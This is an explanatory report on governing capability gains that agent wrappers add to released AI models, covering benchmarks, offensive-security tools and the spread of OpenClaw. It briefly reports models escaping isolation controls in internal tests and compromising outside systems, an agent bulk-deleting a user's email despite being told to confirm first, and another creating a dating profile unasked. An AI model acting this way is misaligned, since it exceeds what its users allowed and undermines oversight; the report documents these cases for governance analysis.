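# Governing AI capability gains that come from open community wrappers

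## Released models and the software people wrap around them

An agent wrapper is software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, but inside a wrapper it can also search the web, edit files, run programs and work through tasks with many steps. AI companies write wrappers for their own models, and so do hobbyists, academics and start-ups, many of whom put the code online for anyone to copy. Wrappers complicate governance because a company can test a model before releasing it, but not inside wrappers that nobody has written yet. The people who write them later are numerous, scattered and mostly outside the rules that bind the company.

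### Models and how developers release them

A model consists of weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the program turns an input into an output. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights on examples, first using a very large body of data and then with further training that refines the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations do it. The organisation that trains the model is the upstream developer.

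A released model is one that people outside the developer can use. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and users reach the model through a chat application or an API, which lets other programs send it text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's involvement. People often call such models open source, though most come without the training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences.

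A developer keeps more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it releases. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching public access to a model's capability, lists what a developer can do when it hosts its own model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of these for a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month.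 A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but others will have saved or reposted the file.

Developers of open-weight models can get some indirect evidence of how their models are used by monitoring the modified versions that people post publicly and by inferring likely misuse from abuse of comparable hosted models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends both methods but acknowledges that developers still can't see most downstream use.

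Open weights also have benefits: people can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a language its developer neglected, and test it for flaws without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Someone writing a wrapper today can therefore choose a strong model, open or closed.

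### What a wrapper does

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one short run of Codex CLI, OpenAI's wrapper for programming work. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The wrapper sends the model a much longer text, which includes general instructions, a list of available tools (among them a shell, which runs commands on the computer), a description of which folders the model may change and when it should ask for permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request.

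The model returns a structured request to run a command that prints the README. The wrapper runs the command on the user's computer, appends the file's contents to the text, and sends it all to the model again. If the model outputs another command, the wrapper runs that too. This repeats until the model outputs an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place, and then the user can type again.

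During this run, the wrapper carries out every action on the computer. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) uses this fact to distinguish the model from the wrapper. The wrapper provides continuity by resending the record, which grows as the run continues. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the wrapper also has to manage the record's length. Codex, for example, replaces a long history with a compact substitute once it passes a set size.

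Larger wrappers do a good deal more. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the work into eight components:

- planning, including when to stop
- memory and the choice of what text the model receives
- tools
- standing instructions
- a sandbox, meaning a technical boundary around files, programs and network connections
- permissions, which settle what the agent may do without asking
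- checks and logs
- housekeeping such as retries and time limits

Some parts of a wrapper, such as its sandbox and permissions, restrain the agent, and one can fail while another still works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the work in its own folder if its permissions allow it. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the wrapper's own shell, so any tool the user adds from elsewhere must enforce its own limits.

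Whoever writes the wrapper therefore determines both what the model can do and how tightly it is constrained. The constraints can matter a lot. Gertler and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation, in which the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower in the production wrapper, with its instructions, than in the research set-up. This figure comes from preliminary experiments on a single evaluation and may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a model's observed safety depends partly on its wrapper, and an outsider who writes a new one may leave out what made the model safer.

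Developers can change a wrapper without retraining the model, and doing so can change the model's test scores several-fold. Engineers more often call the wrapper a "scaffold" or "harness". Some use "scaffold" only for what they prepare in advance and "harness" for the program that runs it, but in practice the two terms overlap.

### Who builds wrappers

A working wrapper can be short. Grootendorst and a co-author wrote one in about 600 lines to teach readers of their book how agents work. It turns Gemma 4, an open-weight model running on the reader's own machine, into an agent with memory, tools and planning. The open projects that people use daily are much bigger. Grootendorst compares four of them, Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw (a personal assistant that works through more than 30 chat channels), and finds that the same model becomes a different agent in each.

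Academics also build wrappers, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Companies that make code editors sell them, as with Cursor. The labs have their own, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI publishes the Codex code, and users can point Codex at any service that follows the same interface, so one lab's wrapper can work with another developer's model. The distinction between company and community wrappers is therefore not very firm.

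*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on hosted GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Developers had published the wrappers for seven of the agents, including products from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance. The index includes only agents with a large following or a large company behind them, so small projects are the most likely to be missing, and it probably understates how much of the field is open.

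### Wrapping, fine-tuning and removing safeguards

Discussions of open models often fail to distinguish three things outsiders can do to a released model. Wrapping adds capability through external software without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on much less data than the original training used. Removing safeguards takes away whatever stops the model from helping with harmful requests, but doesn't necessarily make the model more capable.

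A wrapper only needs to send text to the model and receive text back, so it works on both hosted and open-weight models. Fine-tuning requires the weights themselves or a host that offers fine-tuning as a service. How easily users can avoid a safeguard depends on where it sits. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to avoid, but fine-tuning can undo them and a well-chosen prompt can sometimes bypass them.

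The three are easy to confuse because they overlap, and a person who has the weights can do all of them in an afternoon. A developer might fine-tune a model to use a search engine and then need a wrapper to carry out the searches. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Upstream developers also train some models for use with a particular wrapper.

Several of the technical problems that Casper and colleagues describe concern how to train a model so that harmful fine-tuning is difficult. But even a model that resisted all tampering could become much more capable inside a better wrapper, with its weights and refusals intact. The governance of community wrappers is about that added capability. It includes fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards only where researchers or lawmakers have treated them together with wrapping.

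### The chain of actors and where the rules fall

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The paper defines a downstream developer as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another actor's foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). The definition covers changes to the model's "externals" as well as its weights, so it includes people who write wrappers but not people who use a model unmodified.

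The chain they describe starts with the upstream developer, which buys computing power, gathers data and trains the model. A hosting site or cloud service, such as Hugging Face or Amazon Bedrock, then makes the model available. The downstream developer gets the model there or through the upstream developer's API, and modifies it. Users get the result directly or through an app store. One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a store for applications built on them.

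Regulators have started with upstream developers, and Williams and colleagues think this is sensible because those developers are generally well resourced and can take effective measures. But even if an upstream developer has tested its model and added the safeguards the law requires, a downstream developer can then raise the model's capability or get around those safeguards, and the combination may be untested. Williams and colleagues discuss a duty that policymakers might introduce, requiring downstream developers to test what they have modified. When they wrote, the European Union's AI Office had indicated that it expected very few downstream developers to come under the duties in the EU's AI Act.

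Each side also has only part of the knowledge it would need. The downstream developer may know little about how the upstream developer trained the model, and so may miss a risk or lack the access to fix it. The upstream developer cannot foresee every modification. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells Breeze, a product its customers use to build agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use such an agent, while the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Hosting the model only partly helps the upstream developer. Anthropic's researchers report in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that they have no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single session of an agent's work, so they can see individual steps but often cannot identify the agent taking them.

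Williams and colleagues estimate that downstream developers number in the thousands, from individuals to multinational corporations, and include some malicious actors. Their indicators include the more than 900,000 models reportedly hosted on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of others. They also cite Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models, which grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Neither figure counts wrappers, since the first mostly reflects fine-tuning and the second includes clients who may have modified nothing. Still, it is fairly clear that the number of wrappers is growing, because writing one takes so little work. Williams and colleagues doubt that one rule could suit such a varied group, and they consider remedies ranging from voluntary guidance to direct legal duties.

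They also acknowledged that verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce" in March 2025, perhaps because it is hard to show that a particular modification caused a particular harm.

Most of the added capability is wanted, and any remedy has to account for that. Upstream developers lack the staff and specialist knowledge to fit their models to every hospital, law office or laboratory, so downstream developers do that work. Some of them improve safety, for example by adapting a model to defend computer networks. The best figures on everyday use come from Anthropic, whose researchers sampled nearly a million tool calls (single actions requested by a model) on the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half were for software engineering. The vast majority of the calls were low-risk, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in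 some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Those figures rest on classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests. The figures also describe one company's hosted service, where the host can watch for abuse and close accounts. That gives anyone planning serious harm a reason to use an open-weight model instead, and no company can take a similar sample of how those models are used.

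## How a wrapper raises what a fixed model can do

A wrapper does not change a model's weights, so whatever it adds must come from making better use of them. There is often a lot to gain, because a model that can do every step of a job may still fail at the job if it cannot open a file it needs or carries on after an early mistake. Most parts of a wrapper deal with one such failure.

### What each part repairs

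Without tools, a model cannot look anything up or find out whether the program it just wrote runs. Tools also help with tasks that a model does unreliably on its own, such as arithmetic. Toolformer, an early example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, note that it beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Toolformer needed extra training to use its tools, but developers now train most leading models to use tools before release, so someone writing a wrapper usually only has to describe the tools in the text that the model receives.

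Failures of memory are harder to spot, because they look like a lack of intelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the benchmark's official wrapper. This wrapper discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the wrapper also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI ran the games again with a wrapper that kept the reasoning and summarised a long record instead of cutting it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

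Long tasks also go wrong when the model loses track of what it is doing. A planning prompt asks it to set out the steps first, and the wrapper then stores the plan so that later material does not displace it. Cochise, an open wrapper for penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), does this with two roles (Happe and Cito, *Cochise*, 2026). A planner maintains a written tree of tasks and hands them out one at a time. An executor, a fresh session with the model, runs commands until it finishes the task or reaches a limit, then returns a summary. The wrapper discards the rest of the executor's record, so confusion in one task does not carry over to the next. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding wrapper without this kind of long-term record. In pilot runs on the same practice network, it broke in but did not complete the longer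 chain of attacks that should have followed.

A skill supplies know-how that a model lacks. For example, a model may be able to operate a piece of software but need trial and error to find the right order of steps for a particular job. A page of instructions from someone who has done the job removes that need.

A wrapper that lets a model check its work and retry can keep one error from ruining the rest of the task. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of an agent that had ten hours to train a small model to write code. The wrapper's time limit ended the first training run when about four hours remained. The agent cut its 203,000 training examples to 20,000 and ran the training again. The test program then failed with a message about a missing file, which the agent downloaded. The small model's score on the coding test rose from zero to 37.3%. These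 fixes required no unusual insight, but the agent could make them only because the wrapper returned the error messages and let it continue.

The last two parts, making several attempts and calling other models, spend more computing power on the same task. Repeated attempts help a model that succeeds only some of the time, provided that something can pick out the good attempt. Calls to other models allow a division of labour or a second opinion. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five arrangements over 600 runs, using three models and 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, with the same prompts, tools and budget for each run. A single agent found the flaw and proved that it was exploitable in 50.8% of runs. Three agents working separately, with the wrapper selecting the strongest result, succeeded in 64.2%, but cost about two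 and a half times as much per proven flaw. Adding models can also make a wrapper perform worse. An arrangement in which a central planner picked one suspected flaw and passed it to a specialist succeeded in only 36.7% of runs, probably because it had no second chance if the first choice was wrong.

### How errors add up over a long task

Checking can matter so much because small error rates add up over many steps. If a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

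A wrapper can check every step and give the model one more try when a step is wrong. If the checker is perfect and each try has an independent 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The same model's chance of finishing a 20-step task then rises to about 95%.

Real checkers miss errors, and a model that has failed at a step once is more likely than usual to fail at it again. Let *a* be the chance that a first try succeeds, *d* the share of wrong steps that the checker catches, and *r* the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then

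[*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *r*]ⁿ

With *a* at 95% and *n* at 20, the results are as follows.

| Errors the checker catches | Chance that a retry succeeds | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% |
| All | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 95% | 59% |
| All | 50% | 60% |
| Half | 50% | 47% |

The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If the checker catches half the errors but also rejects a tenth of the correct steps, and the wrapper accepts whatever the second try produces, the 59% falls to about 53%.

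Figures from David and Gervais suggest that real attempts are far from independent. If three agents each had an independent 50.8% chance on every program, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, even though the wrapper tested each suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which is about as reliable as a check can be. The fixed budget may have held the three agents back a little, but the gap arose mostly because some programs were much harder than others. Across all the arrangements, agents proved the flaw in 74.3% of runs on web services and 25.3% on compiled programs. An agent that fails on a hard program will probably fail on it again.

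Wrappers should therefore help most where a computer can easily tell success from failure. In programming, a test passes or fails. Breaking into computers is similar, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. This is one reason to expect wrappers to improve hacking more than, say, legal advice. Retrying an attack has risks, however. Happe and Cito point out that a failed attack can crash the target or set off an alarm, and repeated guesses at a password can lock the account.

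### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement an add-on gives. To calculate it, one takes a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and measures how well it performs with the add-on. One then estimates *C′*, the compute needed to train a model of the same family that performs equally well without the add-on. Then

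compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on some benchmarks, even though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those benchmarks, Toolformer's tools therefore improved its performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Many of the estimates of such gains are lower bounds like this one.

The survey sorted add-ons into five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's reasoning or pass work between copies of it), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the add-ons improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to using more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks. LATS, an agent wrapper, was equivalent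 to more than 10 times the compute on a coding benchmark. Generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and submitting the one a second model rated highest was equivalent to more than 26 times the compute.

To get these gains, users had to spend more on running the model, about 80 times as much with LATS and about 200 times as much when rating 100 answers. But they paid this only for the tasks at hand, whereas the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, according to an estimate cited by Davidson and colleagues. If an add-on needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% of the original training. So people who could never afford to train a leading model could still improve one by an amount that would have cost its developer a great deal. Davidson and colleagues saw this as a governance problem and suggested a safety margin to allow for it.

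The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The models it covers are several generations old, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, relying instead on results in other papers, mostly those that introduced each technique. They had little confidence in any single estimate. METR, which evaluates AI models, made direct measurements in 2024. Some of the add-ons in the survey change the weights, so they are not wrappers in the sense used here. A gain equivalent to five times the training compute on one benchmark is also worth much less than an actual fivefold increase in compute, which would improve the model at nearly everything.

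Compute-equivalent gain cannot measure the most basic thing a wrapper does, which is to connect the model to the world. No amount of training lets a model read a file that nobody has shown it, so the compute-equivalent gain from that connection has no finite value.

### The same models in different wrappers

Wrappers have become much more elaborate since 2023. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of models' accuracy and cost on agent tasks. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on benchmarks that include software engineering, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard typically runs a model in a wrapper specific to the benchmark and in a general one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

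In the most extreme cases, switching from the general wrapper to the specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Better algorithms have been cutting the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so Gundlach and colleagues compare these savings to two years of progress in models.

They also asked whether the model or the wrapper accounts for more of the variation in results. A regression that predicted accuracy from only the benchmark and the cost explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the wrapper improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

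That finding does not mean that a good wrapper would make a poor model better than a good one. How much each factor explains depends on how varied the sample is, and this sample of 18 leading models leaves out weak ones. The method may also slightly overstate how much wrappers matter relative to models. Most of the specialised wrappers appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each to its own benchmark, but it has to give each model one average effect across all benchmarks.

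Some wrappers also affected different models differently. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific data analysis, a wrapper that has the model debug its own code made the models more accurate and cheaper to run. But on GAIA, a set of research questions that call for web searches and other tools, a specialised wrapper improved some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. A model that beat another in the first GAIA wrapper had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the second. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly as many wrapper changes with mixed effects as with uniform ones, and could not fully explain why. One possibility is that some wrappers suit small budgets and others large ones.

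They acknowledge that their analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their direction, is a first pass. Nearly every comparison uses the same general wrapper as the baseline, and the other wrappers would have looked far better against one without tools. Designers may also have fitted the specialised wrappers so closely to their benchmarks that the gains would not carry over to other work. The data cannot show how much skills, memory and the other parts of a wrapper each contribute, and the rate at which wrappers are improving is also unknown.

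### Wrappers from labs and from outsiders

A lab has an advantage in writing a wrapper for its own model because it can train the model inside the wrapper and adjust each to suit the other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's wrapper. They expect joint design to concentrate the industry, since outsiders can't train a leading model around their own wrapper. An outsider's wrapper might even do worse when a new version of the model comes out.

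PostTrainBench provides a more direct comparison of wrappers. It gives agents the ten-hour training task described above, with four small models and seven benchmarks. Rank and colleagues ran three leading models both in their developers' wrappers and in OpenCode, an open-source wrapper that works with models from many companies.

| Model | Developer's wrapper | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 20.2% (Codex CLI) | 7.7% |
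| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.3% (Gemini CLI) | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% (Claude Code) | 17.3% |

The first two scores in the middle column are slightly lower in the paper's full results, at 19.7% and 18.1%. The small models score 7.5% with no further training, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved almost nothing in OpenCode. The gap between its scores in the two wrappers is too wide to be luck. Gemini 3 Pro's gap might be luck, because Rank and colleagues ran these OpenCode combinations only once. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both wrappers. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came second in the whole ranking at 21.6% while running in OpenCode, ahead of every OpenAI model in OpenAI's own wrapper. A general open wrapper therefore need not hold a model back, though it sometimes does so severely.

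Outsiders with no access to a model's weights have also beaten a lab's settings by a wide margin. In July 2026 Zeng, Wang and colleagues, from the company Impossible Research and two American universities, published *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which describes a wrapper called Schema. It has the model write down the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the moves so far and then plan inside it. Schema raised the score of an unchanged GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games to 95.35%, about seven times the 13.3% it had scored in the official wrapper and well above the 38.3% it had scored with OpenAI's settings. Two Claude models together reached about 99%. The team had some help from the test conditions. Anyone can study the public games while designing a wrapper, and Schema replayed games that had gone badly, with a stronger model or setting,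 and kept the better score.

Labs also find it hard to keep any advantage their wrappers have from outsiders. Codex's code is already public, and Claude Code's leaked by accident in March 2026. Someone who copies such a wrapper and uses it with the model it was made for also benefits from the joint training.

### How much of the gain arrives with the model

Cochise, a tool for autonomous penetration testing, has barely 600 lines of code, while three better-known tools have between about 1,800 and 9,100 lines in their core. Happe and Cito intended Cochise as a simple baseline for research rather than a strong competitor. They tested it on a practice network of five Windows servers divided into three domains, each with its own administrators, and gave the agent a foothold inside the network. It compromised an average of about 38 accounts an hour with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 16 with Gemini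 3 Flash. Each model captured all three domains in three runs out of five, though Gemini cost about a twelfth as much.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that cochise improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that began to appear around November 2025. Happe and Cito also attribute the danger to the models rather than to their short program. The factor doesn't cleanly measure the models' contribution, because cochise went through more than one version between the earlier research and the 2026 release. Still, changes to a program this small seem unlikely to account for most of a sixteenfold gain. Happe and colleagues want anyone who publishes such a tool to test it with at least two models, to separate the wrapper's contribution from the model's.

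This is compatible with what Gundlach and colleagues found. New models may transform what a simple wrapper can do over a year or two, but for someone choosing among the leading models on a given day, the choice of wrapper may matter more than the choice of model. The cochise result is awkward for governance, because code that was fairly harmless when published can become dangerous later without anyone changing it.

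### Whether better models will make wrappers unnecessary

Many people who build agents expect models to absorb the work that wrappers now do, and some of this has already happened. In 2023 users had to ask a model to reason step by step, but developers now train models to do so unprompted. Models can also write their own tools. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote programs for reading the board and planning moves in each game, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and patrols.

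Scores in ARC Prize's standard wrapper have risen quickly, mostly because the models improved. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores as 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

But the same results show that the wrapper still matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a wrapper adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5% with a similar adaptation. The standard wrapper carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one, which includes nothing specific to the games, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long records, much as OpenAI had done for GPT-5.6 Sol.

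Memory seems to largely make up for lower reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard wrapper and never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less at every level. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks they address different questions. The standard wrapper compares models under the same minimal conditions, which the foundation thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to handle. The Decoder reported that the foundation defended this choice in a July reply to OpenAI, saying that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. The higher score is the relevant one for anyone asking what a released model can be made to do.

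The earlier arithmetic suggests how both views could be partly right. Suppose a new model raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%. It now completes the 20-step task about 82% of the time unaided, and perfect checking with one retry adds only 18 points, down from 59. Someone who looked only at that task would conclude that wrappers were becoming unnecessary. On a 200-step task, however, the new model succeeds 13% of the time unaided and 98% with the checker. The benefit has shifted to longer tasks, which people tend to give to better models.

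Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will design whatever tools they need on the spot, but think it more likely that wrappers will remain at least as important as they are now. Their data cover too short a period to settle the question. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 supports their view for now, though it comes from one kind of puzzle. Particular techniques do seem to go out of date, and an elaborate wrapper that helps one year may no longer help the next. The simple code that lets a model act and remember what it has done looks most durable, and it is also the easiest to write.

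The prediction that models will absorb wrappers is about models that developers have yet to train. A released model, particularly one whose weights people have downloaded, will not improve by itself. Schema came out when its models were already in use, and it raised their scores without changing them. A wrapper written for a newer model may also raise an older model's scores, or it may lower them, as happened on GAIA.

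## How community wrappers spread and what they have been used for

The best-known early community wrapper was AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. It ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in, but it often got stuck repeating itself. OpenClaw, one programmer's project, appeared in late 2025, when models had become good enough to make a similar idea useful. It gained a mass following in about three months.

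### OpenClaw's first year

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It grew out of an assistant he had built and named after Anthropic's Claude. Users run OpenClaw on their own computers, connect it to a model and give it instructions through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. It can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs and browse the web, and it can act without waiting for a prompt.

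The project changed its name four times in under ten weeks. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic then complained that the name Clawdbot infringed its trademark, so Steinberger switched to Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later he switched to OpenClaw because he had never found Moltbot easy to say.

Much of the publicity came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. Schlicht said he had written none of its code. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, he had told an agent running on OpenClaw to build Moltbook, which had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. That figure doesn't measure how many people were involved, since one person can register many agents.

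By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, the site where most open projects keep their code. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that someone else can develop separately. Neither count measures use well, because people star projects they never install, make forks they never change, and download code without doing either. Still, few open projects have drawn so much attention in 14 weeks.

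Other companies soon built on OpenClaw. Chinese programmers adapted it to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to messaging apps used in China. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks, while several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it.

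On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August, with faster installation, a redesigned interface and shared online sessions. The Register, a technology news site, pointed out that the sandbox was still off by default and that OpenClaw stored passwords unencrypted. The new version was easier for beginners to install but not much safer. People who want stronger isolation can use NanoClaw, an alternative that runs its agents in sealed-off environments.

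### Why wrappers spread quickly and nobody can recall them

Giving away a wrapper costs its author almost nothing, however many people take it. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Steinberger did not have to train a model, and his users supply their own machines and model access, so he did not have to pay for their computing. A company that hosts a popular model, by contrast, has to buy more computing power as it gains users.

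Users can also change the model a wrapper runs on. OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, among others, so a company that limits the use of its hosted model with OpenClaw may only push users to a competitor or an open-weight model. When a better model comes out, people who already have a wrapper can switch to that model, and their copy becomes more capable, as cochise did.

Improvements to OpenClaw spread through skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, for example on how to operate a particular program. Some skills come with the software, and users can install others for everything the agent does or for a single project, whose own skills take precedence. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, someone who has worked out how to do a job can often write a skill without programming and share it through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.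 Anyone can download skills from ClawHub, but some have turned out to be malicious.

As with downloaded weights, nobody can take back the copies of OpenClaw on private machines. This limits what a maintainer can do about safety, because a stricter default reaches only the users who install the update, and anyone who dislikes a restriction can edit it out. Often users can just turn the restriction off in the settings. Hermes, an open agent that the AI company Nous Research released in February 2026, has a "YOLO mode" that stops it asking a person to approve risky commands. The labs' own coding wrappers have similar settings, because constant requests for approval make an agent slow and tiresome to use.

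Hermes runs continuously and builds up a memory across sessions. It had more than 140,000 stars by July, so OpenClaw was not the only wrapper to become popular.

In early 2026 an attacker slipped a malicious package into an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Krebs on Security, citing the security firm grith.ai, reports that the update installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it.

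### Everyday uses and accidents

People mostly use these wrappers for ordinary work. Small businesses and freelancers use OpenClaw to find possible customers, check their websites and keep sales records up to date. Krebs on Security quotes testimonials that the security company Snyk gathered from developers. Some describe building websites from their phones while putting a baby to sleep, or leaving agents to fix failing tests while they were away from their desks. These testimonials come from satisfied users, so they may not be representative.

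*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes a longer case, in which an academic physician-scientist kept an always-on agent for 115 days in the first half of 2026. The set-up included lasting memory, local files, outside tools, scheduled routines and explicit safety rules. Because the researcher was studying their own use, the case shows that one careful person could keep such an agent running for months, but not how much it would help anyone else.

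Things also go wrong for ordinary users. In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was part of the model's input text, which a model may fail to follow. A permission setting in the wrapper's code that blocked deletions would have been a stronger safeguard. Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had made him a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening matches without being explicitly told to.

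Other users left their OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of these pages, from which an outsider could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that anyone who can't use a command line should not run the software.

### Rebuilding the source code of games

Some uses divide opinion without being plainly harmful. Commercial video games are sold as finished programs, without their source code. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct that code, partly so that old games can run on new machines. Reconstructing one game used to take a volunteer team years. By October 2026 AI agents had made the work much faster, as 404 Media reported in "Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down..." (October 2026). Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft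 Office products were also appearing, and their status under copyright law was unclear.

Decompiling a game suits agents because a computer can check the result. TechSpot's "Decompilation on Steroids" (October 2026) explains that the agent can automatically compare its reconstruction with the original game.

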